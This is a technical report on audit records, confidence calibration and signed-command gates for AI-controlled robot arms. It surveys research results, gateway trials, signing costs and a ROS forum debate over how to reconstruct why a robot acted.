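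These results are good, but they cover a small set of attacks that the researchers designed themselves. All the attacks targeted computer files, where software can detect exactly what a program touches. A robot's checker would have to work out from cameras and joint positions whether a movement was about to hit someone, which is much harder. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet built a reliable checker for unrestricted actions or tested the whole scheme over a robot's working life.

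Qin and colleagues also tried to identify models by their behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 24 multiple-choice questions about robot tasks and rules, three times each, and both gave the approved answer every time, so the test couldn't have detected a swap between them. The researchers conclude that behavioural tests can never establish which model is running. Two models may agree on any fixed set of questions, but this set was too easy to be a strong test. *API-TAIL* can often tell models apart because it examines the wording of free text, which varies much more than a choice between options.

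The investigator also can't answer the question about the crate from a digest of permissions, because two very different sets of weights could operate under the same document. The record would also need a digest of the weights, recomputed after every update. That is practical if the arm learns overnight, but harder if its weights change during the shift.

### One command, several contributors

More than one model can contribute to a robot's action. In the warehouse, a planner chose the crate and a second model moved the arm. A single model field suits some robots even less well. In *LEAP* (2026), a language model writes only the constraints that a movement must satisfy, and an ordinary solver with no AI model in it works out the movement and checks it. It would be misleading to name the language model as the source of that movement or to leave it out of the record.

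*KNOX* (2026), a system for running AI models under regulatory controls, records each contribution separately. It produces a hardware-signed statement for every model call and every sub-task that one component hands to another. A similar record for the crate could contain six linked entries.

| Contributor | Part in the move | What the entry should contain | Evidence of identity |
|---|---|---|---|
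| **Planning model, on a remote server** | Chose the crate and its destination | Version; digests of the system prompt, request and reply; whether it was a fallback | Provider's signature, ideally with attestation |
| **Vision-language-action model, on the arm** | Turned the instruction into movements | Digests of the weights, instruction, images and joint positions; random seed | Attestation where available; otherwise a re-run |
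| **Conversion software** | Turned the model's output into physical units | Digests of the ranges and gripper settings | Digest of the software |
| **Confidence software** | Produced the figure 0.87 | Method, version and the output it scored | Digest of the software |
| **Enforcement point** | Compared 0.87 with 0.85 and released the command | Digests of the site's rules and the supervisor's grant; decision and time | Its own signature |
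| **Controller** | Drove the motors and corrected errors | Software version; planned and actual path | Controller's own log |

Each component's log entry should include the digest of the output it received from the previous component. The movement model's entry, for instance, would contain the digest of the planner's reply. An investigator could then find where the move went wrong. If the planner named the wrong crate, the fault occurred before the movement model acted. If the planner named the right crate and the movement model's output looks sensible, but the conversion software doubles it, the cause is probably a wrong range.

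The images take up the most space, so the site could record only their digests and keep the images themselves for a limited time, or longer after an accident. If the integrator can't afford all of this, it should start by keeping copies of the weight file and conversion settings and recording their digests. That costs very little, and the next update may overwrite the originals.

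## Experiments on whether a robot model's confidence can be trusted

A digest of the confidence software can identify the program that produced the crate command's 0.87, but it doesn't show what that probability refers to. It could be the probability that the planner understood the supervisor, that moving this crate is the right step, that the arm will grip the crate and put it down in the right place, or that nobody will get hurt.

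Whether a command should pass the gate can depend on whether the gate checks the movement model's confidence or the confidence for the whole job. Suppose the planner has understood the order with probability 0.97, its plan is then right with probability 0.95, and the arm then completes the move with probability 0.87. The probability that everything goes right is 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.87, or about 0.80. If the gate requires at least 0.85, the movement model's 0.87 would pass, but the whole job's 0.80 would not.

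Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Action*, asked agents playing the video game Minecraft how confident they were in what they perceived and, separately, in what they planned to do. They checked perception against the game's own data and planning against whether the task succeeded. Prompts that made the agents reason step by step brought their confidence closer to their actual performance, but the agents still had trouble when several explanations fitted what they had observed.

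The robot experiments below measure success at the task, not safety. A typical test would count moving a crate to a shelf as a success even if the crate hit somebody's foot on the way. A confidence figure based on such outcomes therefore does not estimate the risk of injury.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

Let C be the reported confidence and let Y be 1 if the command succeeds and 0 if it fails. The confidence is perfectly calibrated if

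P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every value of c.

Nobody can check this exactly from a limited number of commands, so researchers sort the commands into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its success rate. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) |accₘ − confₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of commands in bin m, N is the total, accₘ is the success rate and confₘ is the mean confidence. The table works this out for 200 invented crate moves.

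| Reported confidence | Commands | Mean confidence | Successes | Success rate | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | 40 | 0.70 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 60 | 0.80 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Above 0.85 | 100 | 0.87 | 78 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Total | 200 | | 149 | 0.745 | | ECE = 0.070 |

The calibration error is largest in the only group that passes the gate, although the overall ECE of 0.07 looks low. The estimate is also rough, because with 78 successes in 100 commands the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.70 to 0.86.

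A low ECE doesn't prove that the figure is useful either. If the software attached 0.745 to every command, its ECE on these 200 moves would be zero, but nobody could use the figure to pick out the risky ones. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found this in practice when it compared its own method with a constant guess equal to the robot's past success rate. The constant guess had the lower ECE, 0.017 against 0.062. The paper also measured AUROC, the chance that a random failure gets a lower confidence than a random success. The constant guess scored 0.5, the same as guessing at random, while the paper's method scored 0.876.

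The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is the outcome, and lower is better. Always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

### Figures that a language model writes

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to have the planner write a number in its answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on text-only household chores, adventure games and online shopping. At each step, the model wrote how likely the whole task was to succeed. The estimates had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, so they were little or no better than guessing at telling successful tasks from failures.

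Hathidara then trained the model with a reward of 1 − (c − y)², which is highest on average when c equals the true chance of success. The AUROC rose to between 0.68 and 0.85 on recorded runs. When the model trained on live household tasks, its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

Most of the improvement came from the trained model recognising which tasks were difficult. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A warehouse planner with this weakness might report lower confidence for awkward crates than for easy ones, but fail to detect that a particular attempt was going wrong. In two of the three environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the answer predicted success better than the trained model.

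In one test, the untrained model wrote a properly formatted confidence figure only 8 per cent of the time, and the software filled in 0.5 for the rest. Filling in a default is reasonable in an experiment, but in a robot's record it would be false evidence of the model's confidence.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that noisy sources such as web search make language-model agents systematically overconfident. A planner that looked up crates in an unreliable stock database might have the same problem.

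### Probabilities inside the movement model

Some vision-language-action models choose each movement from a list of discrete options, called tokens, much as a language model chooses words. The model gives every option a probability. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, turned these into a confidence figure by averaging the probabilities of the chosen tokens:

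c = (1/D) Σ p_d,

where p_d is the probability of the d-th chosen token and D is the number of tokens. In OpenVLA, one of the models they tested, there are seven, one for each part of the movement, such as a rotation of the wrist or the closing of the gripper.

The experiments covered four models, one of them also in compressed versions, on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. There were 22 combinations of model and task group, with 500 attempts at each. Confidence was recorded before the robot moved. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and actual success rate, ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. The worst result came from OpenVLA on long tasks, where it succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time.

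A capable robot can also have poorly calibrated confidence. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2 per cent of attempts at one group of tasks, but its ECE was 0.162. With so few failures, most of that error must have come from confidence that was too low, which would make a gate refuse acceptable commands. OpenVLA's ECE on another group rose from 0.060 to 0.091 when its weights were compressed to 4 bits, although it fell slightly on a third group. An integrator should therefore calibrate the copy that runs on the robot.

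The underlying problem is that a token's probability concerns the next movement, not the whole task. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of human demonstrators who randomly open and close an empty gripper while the arm travels. A model that copies them perfectly will give opening and closing a probability of 0.5 each, though the choice doesn't affect the outcome.

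Conversely, a robot that has dropped an object beyond recovery may still give its next movement a high probability. Zollo and Zemel found that calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. How far the 0.87 can be trusted therefore depends partly on whether it was produced before the arm moved or midway through the task.

*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) points out that averaging over time can also hide low confidence at a critical moment. Suppose the arm's confidence is 0.95 in nine readings while it travels and 0.30 in one reading as it grips the crate. The average is 0.885, which passes the gate.

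Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compared several simple summaries of the token probabilities, in simulation and on recorded runs of two real robots. The AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.63. The dataset from one of the real robots had equal numbers of successes and failures, and on it the summaries' Brier scores were between 0.28 and 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that always answering 0.5 would have scored.

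The probabilities became more useful once the researchers trained a small network to predict success from them. For a run with T steps, the network minimises

Σ (fₜ − fₜ₊₁)² + (f_T − y)²,

where fₜ is its estimate at step t and the sum covers every step but the last. The last term pulls the final estimate towards the real outcome, and the others pull each earlier estimate towards the one after it. With OpenVLA in simulation, this raised the AUROC to about 0.73 on tasks the network had not trained on. On new tasks with the real robot just mentioned, it reached only 0.57.

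### Disagreement between copies of a model

Many newer robot models use flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a smooth movement. These models produce no token probabilities, so confidence has to be estimated another way, such as by generating several movements and checking whether they agree.

Zollo and Zemel had a language model reword each instruction 20 times and averaged the resulting confidence figures. For OpenVLA, this cut the ECE on one group of tasks from 0.088 to 0.053. The robot still followed the original wording, which mattered because the rewordings produced exactly the same first movement, excluding the gripper, only 10 to 43 per cent of the time.

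Repeated answers from one model have a weakness, which is that the model may make the same mistake every time. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same data in a different order. The copies should agree where they had plenty of examples and diverge where they had few. At each stage s of turning noise into movement, from 0 to 1, a copy computes a velocity v, the direction and size of the next change. The researchers averaged

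[s/(1 − s)] ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

over the stages, starting from several samples of noise, and treated a high result as a warning of failure.

Their tests covered a simulated pushing task, altered LIBERO scenes and a real arm with unfamiliar objects in the background. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was 72 per cent overall and 73 per cent on the real arm, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Running the second copy added 89 milliseconds to each calculation. Slightly altering one model's weights instead of training a second copy added only 29 milliseconds but lowered balanced accuracy on the real arm to 68 per cent.

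In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) also altered the weights and found that this consistently beat repeated sampling from one model when conditions changed.

Disagreement is not a probability, even if software rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and writes 0.87 in the record. The figure has no established connection to a success rate until somebody compares it with real outcomes.

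### Estimators and alarms outside the model

VLAConf, the method of Huang and colleagues, makes that comparison. A small network measures how far the robot model's internal state is from those in successful demonstrations at the same stage of the task. A second step converts this distance u into a probability,

p = 1/(1 + e^(αu − β)),

choosing α and β to fit runs whose outcomes are known.

The researchers tested it in 151 runs on a real arm. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.101 for putting a cup on a table, 0.053 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.158 for folding a towel, which succeeded only half the time. The results are encouraging, but about 50 runs per task is too few for reliable estimates across several confidence bins. Zollo and Zemel used only simulation because an equivalent study on real robots would take thousands of runs.

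Huang and colleagues also tested whether the estimate could help someone decide when to intervene. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 88.7 per cent of runs by itself. When an expert model briefly took over in the 10 per cent of runs with the worst scores, success rose to 94.7 per cent. The researchers selected those runs using their complete score histories, which a live system would not have in time to intervene. When the expert took over in 30 per cent of runs, success rose only to 92.0 per cent.

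A failure detector only has to raise an alarm. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one on the moments leading up to a failure so that it could give a warning in time to stop the robot. It adds about 0.12 milliseconds per step and also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp. Google's Gemini model labelled their 3,180 runs, so some of the recorded failure times may be wrong. Other detectors, including *VLA-FAIL* (2026), need no examples of failure, which is useful because collecting them on a real robot causes damage.

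Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate the chance that an alarm is genuine as at least

πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)α],

where π is the share of runs that fail, β is the minimum share of failures the detector catches and α is the maximum share of successes it wrongly flags. If the warehouse arm fails 2 per cent of the time and the detector catches 80 per cent of failures with a 10 per cent false alarm rate, only about 14 per cent of its alarms are genuine. Staff might soon start to ignore them.

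### Sets of options with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction produces a set of options instead of a single confidence score. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced this method to language-model planning for robots with a system called KnowNo. If the set contains only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

To set up such a system, the integrator first collects n past situations in which the right option is known. For each one, it computes sᵢ = 1 − fᵢ, where fᵢ is the planner's score for the right option. To allow an error rate ε, it sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

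k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q. In a new situation, the set contains every option whose score is at least 1 − q.

With 99 past situations and an error rate of 10 per cent, k is 90. If the 90th value is 0.75, options scoring at least 0.25 stay in the set. If the planner then scores crate A at 0.60, crate B at 0.30 and crate C at 0.10, the set contains A and B, and the robot asks which one to move. If A scores 0.87, no other crate can reach 0.25, so the robot moves A.

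The set will then contain the right option in at least 90 per cent of situations, as long as the new ones resemble the old ones. This is an average over all situations, including those in which the robot asks, so the robot could be right in fewer than 90 per cent of the cases where it acts without asking. The guarantee also covers only the choice of crate, not whether the arm will drop it.

A planner could meet any target by always asking for help, so researchers also measure how often it asks. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduced the number of requests by accounting for conformal prediction when training the planner, and tested the planner mainly on instructions in a simple grid world.

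Failure detectors use the same mathematics to set their thresholds. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses successful runs to set a threshold that changes during the task. This controls false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures, which matter more to anyone standing next to the arm. Podolinsky and colleagues set targets for both kinds of error.

### Unfamiliar tasks and scenes

These guarantees depend on the new commands being like the ones used for calibration. In a warehouse, a new type of crate, a replacement camera or different lighting can easily break that condition.

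Podolinsky and colleagues trained and calibrated their detector 14 times on simulated tasks, each time keeping some tasks back as unfamiliar ones. In the runs where it gave a guarantee, the detector always met its targets on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it met its false alarm target in 40 to 86 per cent of those runs, depending on the target, and its target for early warnings in 57 to 90 per cent. Two older ways of setting the threshold met the false alarm target at most 21 per cent of the time. The new method gave no guarantee in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, which is much better than giving the integrator a threshold that doesn't work.

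On a real robot, the detector's score for early warnings fell from 47.6 on familiar tasks to 25.8 on an unfamiliar one. Random alarms would score about 20, so the detector kept little of its advantage over chance. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found a smaller drop for their best detector on a real arm, from an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.68.

VLAConf had an average ECE of only 0.020 to 0.043 on altered versions of LIBERO, but this test of changed conditions was easier than it looks because Huang and colleagues had first recalibrated VLAConf on runs from each altered version. The result is good evidence that recalibration works, but it doesn't show that an earlier calibration will stay accurate after conditions in a warehouse change.

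### What a threshold of 0.85 implies

As with emergency stops, the right threshold for a gate depends on what each outcome is worth. Let B be the benefit of a successful move, C the cost of a failed one and p the true probability of success. If refusing the command costs nothing, the arm should move when

pB − (1 − p)C > 0, or equivalently p > C/(B + C).

A threshold of 0.85 means that C/(B + C) = 0.85, so C = (0.85/0.15)B, or about 5.7B. An integrator who chose 0.85 has therefore treated the harm of a failed move as about 5.7 times the benefit of a successful one, perhaps without realising it.

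If the crate command's 0.87 is calibrated, the expected gain is

0.87B − 0.13 × 5.67B ≈ +0.13B.

If such commands really succeed 78 per cent of the time, as in the invented table, it is

0.78B − 0.22 × 5.67B ≈ −0.47B.

An error of nine percentage points turns a small gain into a loss more than three times as large, although the command passes the gate either way.

Refusal usually causes some loss too, such as a delay or a worker's time. If that loss is R, the threshold falls to (C − R)/(B + C). When R is half of B, the threshold is about 0.775, so the arm should move even at a true success rate of 78 per cent. Thresholds should also vary with the load. If dropping a crate of glassware causes a loss of 20B, the arm needs a probability of success above 0.95. RCAN's gates set one minimum for each type of permission, so they can't adjust the threshold to the load.

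Injury needs a separate estimate. If q is the probability that the move injures someone and H is the harm, the expected value falls by qH. With H at 10,000B, an injury risk of one in 75,000 cancels the gain of 0.13B. No confidence figure in these experiments is nearly precise enough to detect a risk that small. The site has to control that risk with guards, speed limits and sensors that detect people, whatever the model's confidence.

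### Whether the number helps or misleads

The objection to recording confidence is that a figure such as 0.87 can be mistaken for a measured success rate. An investigator may conclude that the integrator knowingly accepted a 13 per cent chance of failure, when nobody had compared the software's figures with outcomes. The true rate could be lower, as with OpenVLA on long tasks, or higher, as with UniVLA. A gate that relies on an untested figure can also make a site look careful when it is not, and draw attention away from better evidence, such as how often the arm had dropped that type of crate before.

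This is a strong reason not to present an untested score as a probability, but a weak reason not to store it. Someone can later work out how often commands marked 0.87 succeeded only if the site has kept every score with its outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also show that raw scores with little value can become informative once researchers fit them to outcomes.

Using a model's confidence to block commands needs more justification than recording it. Before relying on such a gate, the integrator should show, on its own robot and tasks, that commands above the threshold succeed clearly more often than those below it. The gate makes this harder to check over time, because refused commands have no outcomes. One remedy is to run a sample of refused commands under supervision, with nobody near the arm.

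Repeated attempts also weaken a gate. Suppose noise in the score gives a bad command a 20 per cent chance of scoring above 0.85. If the software may try four times, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. A calibration based on first attempts would no longer apply.

### What the confidence field should contain

A confidence score of 0.87 on its own leaves out nearly everything an investigator would need to interpret it. A fuller entry for the crate command might look like this, with invented values.

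```json
"confidence": {
  "value": 0.87,
  "raw_score": 0.94,
  "event": "crate at named destination within 60 s, undamaged",
  "estimated_at": "before first movement",
  "method": "separate success estimator, version 1.4",
  "calibrated_for_model": "crate-mover, 2026-05, weight digest 9f2c...",
  "calibration_data": "412 crate moves at this site, 18 May to 1 June 2026",
  "calibration_date": "2026-06-02",
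  "result_near_value": "104 of 120 moves scored 0.85 to 0.90 succeeded",
  "threshold": 0.85,
  "attempt": 1
}
```

The event matters most, because without it nobody can tell whether the prediction came true. It should be something another system can check, such as where the crate ended up, which the stock system records. The method shows whether the planner wrote the number or a separate program computed it. The raw score lets an expert redo the calibration if the integrator's turns out to be wrong.

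The success rate of moves with confidence near this value is more useful than the overall expected calibration error (ECE), since a good average can hide a large error just above the threshold. The robot succeeded in 104 of 120 such moves, or 87 per cent, which supports the value. But with only 120 moves, the true rate could still be several points below the threshold.

The calibration data and date let an investigator check whether the crate, the camera and the model were the same as in the tests. If any of them changes, the software should leave out "value" and keep only the raw score until the integrator has retested the system. A gate that requires a calibrated figure would then block the command or send it to a person.

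## Trials on running systems and what robot developers report

RCAN's maintainer has tested its signed commands on a real robot. Merry (2026), in *Driving a Real Robot from a Terminal*, used an SO-ARM101, a hobby arm with six servo motors, with a depth camera and a Raspberry Pi computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, operated the robot from an ordinary terminal. Its task was to find a red LEGO brick and drop it in a bowl.

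Merry first tried the arm without the protocol, posing it by hand and replaying the recorded joint angles, but the brick landed beside the bowl. Merry then had the software plan the grasp from the camera image. This also failed, which Merry attributed to the limited range of the arm's wrist.

### Three refusals and one reading

In the signed test, requests went to a gateway, the only program with access to the motors. For each request, the gateway checked one signature on the ROBOT.md file, which declares the robot's capabilities and safety limits, and another on the command. It fetched the signers' public keys over the internet from the Robot Registry Foundation's registry. When both signatures were valid, it returned the arm's joint angles and motor temperatures.

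Merry then tried three bad requests, and the gateway refused each one with a specific reason. In one, Merry changed a single field after signing, and the gateway reported that the signature did not verify. Another was signed with "rogue-operator-9999", a key that was not in the registry. In the last, the ROBOT.md file had no signature.

The accepted request only read the arm's state, so this trial never used a signed command to move anything. Merry says the same gating applies to movements, but also describes a stricter rule for them, which prevents a caller with read-only permission from driving the motors. The trial didn't test that rule.

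The signature also belonged to "bob-operator-2026", which identifies an operator, not a model. If Merry had replaced Claude with another model in the same terminal, the signatures would have looked the same. Both the ROBOT.md file and the command carried that identity's signature, so whoever held its key could presumably have rewritten the robot's declared limits too.

The trial didn't test confidence either. OpenCastor's page for a May 2026 release of *robot-md-gateway* lists confidence gates and human approval gates as work for a later phase, so the gateway might have treated a command marked 0.12 the same as one marked 0.87.

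### Signed commands that did move the arm

Other tests by the same project did move an SO-ARM101. robot-md's *Watch it run* reports five sets of runs on Merry's robot Bob.

| Test | Runs | Result | Median time | 95% of runs within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the arm's serial port without the gateway | 10 | Operating system refused all 10 | Not given | Not given |
| Dispatch a command through the gateway | 100 | All succeeded | 21 ms | 25 ms |
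| Send an old command again | 10 | Gateway refused all 10 | Not given | Not given |
| Move one joint | 100 | All reached the target | 341 ms | 369 ms |
| Move all six joints | 100 | All reached the target | 509 ms | 759 ms |

In the six-joint test, "reached" meant within 0.07 radians, or about 4 degrees, of the target. The default tolerance is 0.02 radians, but the shoulder sagged under the arm's weight. On an arm with a one-metre reach, an error of 0.07 radians at the shoulder would put a crate about 7 centimetres out of place.

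No AI model composed these movements. According to *so-arm101-actuator*, the page for the arm's driver, a script sent commands that somebody had signed beforehand, and a random number generator produced the poses for the six-joint test. On 4 June Bob picked up a red brick by itself using the camera, but robot-md gives no gateway records for that demonstration.

A run of perfect results also leaves some room for failure. If n independent tests all succeed, the true failure rate could, at 95 per cent confidence, still be as high as

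1 − 0.05^(1/n).

That is about 3 per cent for 100 tests and 26 per cent for 10. For software, the variety of tests matters more than the number, since ten identical replays will usually give the same result. robot-md describes its replay test as "in-process", so the test probably doesn't show whether the list of used commands survives a restart, which Morrison and Whiteside's envelope requires.

The project hasn't measured how quickly a physical emergency stop works, because Bob doesn't have one. For this reason, robot-md labels the whole set of evidence "provisional".

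On 9 May 2026 a reset of the registry invalidated every certificate and log entry issued until then, including those for these tests, and certificate numbering restarted at 1. If the crate had fallen on someone in April, an investigator in June could no longer have relied on the registry's log. An outside log is useful in a dispute only if its operator keeps it running, with its old entries, until the dispute ends.

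### A gate and a log for software agents

Nian and colleagues measured the delay that a similar gate adds for software agents, which query databases and send emails but don't drive motors. Their gate, Aegis, intercepts each call an agent makes to an outside tool, extracts the text, scans it for signs of risk and applies the site's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and adds a signed entry to a hash chain.

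Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls. That delay is negligible when a language model takes between 1 and 30 seconds to answer, but an arm that receives 50 commands a second has only 20 milliseconds for each. The slowest 1 per cent of Aegis's checks took at least 23.1 milliseconds, so about one command every two seconds would be late. The robot-md gateway's median of 21 milliseconds would be too slow if it handled commands one at a time. Either system would be fast enough to check the whole step "move the crate" rather than each command.

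Nian and colleagues also ran a code scanner, Agent Audit, on six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, but only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. Almost two-thirds of the 617 concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers argue that such a tool can't produce a trustworthy record of its actions. This evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge, because the scanner looked for security flaws and didn't test whether anyone could reconstruct an incident from the logs.

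A third experiment tested a way to identify which agent wrote a text when logs are missing. Each agent left a secret statistical pattern in its choice of words, which an auditor with the keys could later detect. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the tokens to the right agent. When every agent's identity was stripped out, its agent-level score was only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, though competing methods scored at most 4.2 per cent. In the crate's case, the method might help to identify the planner behind a long written plan, but it wouldn't identify the movement model, which writes no text.

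Nian and colleagues tested these tools separately and did not fully audit any single system. They also acknowledge that robots may need kinds of evidence that their framework leaves out, because robots' actions have physical effects and tight timing.

### The time it takes to sign

RCAN lists measurements on a robot's own hardware, a Raspberry Pi 5, as "in progress". These are timings for its confidence gate, human approval gate, log writing and ML-DSA-65 signatures.

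RCAN's *§23 Safety Benchmark Protocol* provides a procedure for some of these tests. It sets time limits of 2 milliseconds for the confidence gate, 5 for checking a movement against the robot's limits, 50 for the whole path and 100 for an emergency stop. By default, the test calls each piece of software 20 times with made-up inputs and no robot. It doesn't time signing. Its report includes a 99th percentile, but 20 runs are far too few to estimate one.

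Signing could easily be the slowest part of making these records. RCAN names dilithium-py as its reference implementation for Python, and the library's documentation, *A pure python implementation of ML-DSA (FIPS 204)*, gives an average of 62 milliseconds per ML-DSA-65 signature on a laptop processor. At that speed, a robot signing 50 commands a second would need 3.1 seconds of computing for every second of movement. The developer wrote the library for teaching and warns against using it for any real cryptography, which is a better reason to replace it than its speed.

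Compiled code is much faster. The benchmark *Sign/ML-DSA-65* reports an average of 2 milliseconds per signature, so signing 50 commands a second would use about a tenth of one processor core. In *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a drone developer measured about half a millisecond for ML-DSA-87, a stronger version, but on a server-class chip rather than a flight computer. Neither figure comes from a robot running ROS 2, so an integrator would have to time signing on the robot itself.

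### What signatures do to storage

At 50 commands a second, an arm that works around the clock receives 50 × 86,400 = 4,320,000 commands a day. If each signature takes s bytes and covers b commands, the signatures take up

4,320,000 × s / b bytes a day.

An ML-DSA-65 signature is 3,309 bytes long and an Ed25519 signature only 64, according to RCAN.

| One signature for | Signatures a day | ML-DSA-65 | Ed25519 |
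|---|---|---|---|
| Every command | 4,320,000 | 14.3 GB | 0.28 GB |
| Every second (50 commands) | 86,400 | 286 MB | 5.5 MB |
| Every minute (3,000 commands) | 1,440 | 4.8 MB | 0.09 MB |

RCAN encodes signatures as text, which makes them a third longer, so signing every command with ML-DSA-65 would produce about 19 GB of signatures a day. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) logged software agents' actions in hash-chained records that averaged 711 bytes, which would come to 3.1 GB a day at the same command rate. Adding a record took a median of 22 microseconds.

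The software can sign a batch by building the same kind of digest tree as a transparency log and signing only the top digest. To prove later that the crate command was among the 50 in its batch, the integrator needs that signature, the record and six other digests totalling 192 bytes. The integrator can recompute those digests from the stored records when somebody asks for proof.

Batching delays signing, so with one batch a second, the arm could already be moving before the crate's record is signed, and a power cut could leave the last second of records unsigned. Batching also doesn't help a gateway that has to verify each command before releasing it. The drone developer signs only critical commands, such as arming the motors or changing the route, and uses keyed hashes for routine telemetry. A sensible approach for the warehouse would be to sign "move the crate" immediately and batch the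 hundreds of small corrections that follow.

Recording less saves space but can make faults harder to trace. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 runs and tried to trace each back to the step that caused it. They succeeded in 98.3 per cent of runs with full records, which included where the agent's information came from, but in only 16.7 per cent with a log of tool calls.

### The argument among ROS developers

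Robot developers don't all agree that they need new records. In *The accountability gap in ROS2*, a thread on the Open Robotics forum, Altunbulak (2026) argued that ordinary recordings show what a robot did but not why. When a robot stops, the log identifies the software that stopped it but not the written safety rule behind the stop. If a safety layer slows the robot down, there is no signed record of the planner's original command. ROS 2 also has no standard place to note whether the robot followed a language model's suggestion or overrode it. Altunbulak thought that a recording and a spreadsheet would not pass a regulator's audit.

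Geoff Biggs, a robotics engineer, disagreed with much of this. He said engineers already have widely used tools for tracing a robot's behaviour back to its written requirements, and many safety standards call for safety layers that simply stop a robot. He didn't think a log file and a spreadsheet were a good approach, or one that would scale, but said "it's not wrong". He agreed that robotics needs better ways to get from what happened to why. Slow investigations work in aerospace because accidents there are rare, but accidents involving autonomous machines may not be rare enough for that.

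Altunbulak conceded the point about safety stops and admitted to overstating the one about audits. The narrower claim was that, for a decision logged at, say, 14:32:07, a signed chain lets the operator show which version of the safety policy was running and which rule fired, and prove that nobody has changed either since. With a spreadsheet, a safety officer has to trust the operator on this.

The narrower claim is much better. Tools that trace requirements during design don't prove which rules were on the robot that afternoon. But an operator who holds the key can rewrite the chain and re-sign it, so the safety officer would still want an external timestamp. Biggs is also right that a plain log may be enough when nobody disputes it, and many incidents are never disputed.

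Altunbulak would let language models only suggest actions, leave the decision to fixed rules, and log any difference between the suggestion and the decision. This is close to the orchestrator that Liu and colleagues tested, and it could still let through a valid command to move the wrong crate.

### Recorders, gates and a checker

Altunbulak's own tool, Kyvern, records each decision with the rule that fired, the policy version, a signature and the digest of the previous entry. It returns a decision only once the entry is on disk, and returns an error if the write fails. However, Kyvern doesn't sit between the command and the motors, so software that ignores the error can still move the robot.

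Sentinel Ledger, from a developer called JakPot42, puts its recorder in the command path. Before forwarding a command, the recorder logs the planner's request, any change the safety layer made, the rule behind that change, and a digest identifying the software and rules running at the time. A small gate next to the motors rejects any command that isn't wrapped in the next record in the recorder's chain.

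The gate can't verify that the record reached the disk. If the recorder forwarded record 500 and lost power before saving it, the arm would still move. After restarting, the recorder would presumably continue from record 499, and the gate would detect the gap. JakPot42 says one unrecorded command can get through this way, and more with a worse recorder. So far Sentinel Ledger has run only on a simulated conveyor belt.

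The two developers learned from each other. Kyvern checked that outside timestamps matched its chain, but not how late they were. Altunbulak adopted this check from Sentinel Ledger and credited Sentinel Ledger for it. Altunbulak later made Kyvern's code private while working with its first partners, so outsiders can no longer inspect it freely.

RLSOK is meant to address cases where robot software keeps running after someone has withdrawn its approval. In *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, its maintainer described it as a check, made just before each command, that the software release, the robot and its configuration still match what a person approved. One reader replied that neither the website nor the code made clear what RLSOK did.

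The maintainer then reported a test on simulated hardware with five joints. After approving one motor controller, the maintainer switched to another, and RLSOK's answer changed from WOULD_ALLOW to WOULD_BLOCK. The test was an improvement on the first description, but it had no pending command to block, and RLSOK's latest releases send no robot commands. In Tushar's *Exploring Runtime Trust and Authorization Patterns for ROS2-Based Autonomous Systems*, another thread on the forum, an RLSOK developer describes refusals that include digests of both the approved configuration and the one found on the robot. RCAN's records lack this pair of digests. For the crate, the pair could show whether anyone had changed the 0.85 threshold.

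Quaill checks recordings only after the run. From a ROS recording, it determines whether the robot's software, an identified person or nobody was in control at each moment, and whether anyone has edited the file or cut it short. It depends on a small extra program that adds chained digests while the robot runs.

Quaill's developer first tried it on made-up logs, then on a real ROS 2 recording of a simulated robot whose scripted operator took over twice. All 1,694 links in the chain matched a message in the recording, which showed that ROS 2's recorder had stored exactly the bytes Quaill had hashed. The method would fail if they differed even slightly. An outside service had also stamped all seven chain heads Quaill sent out.

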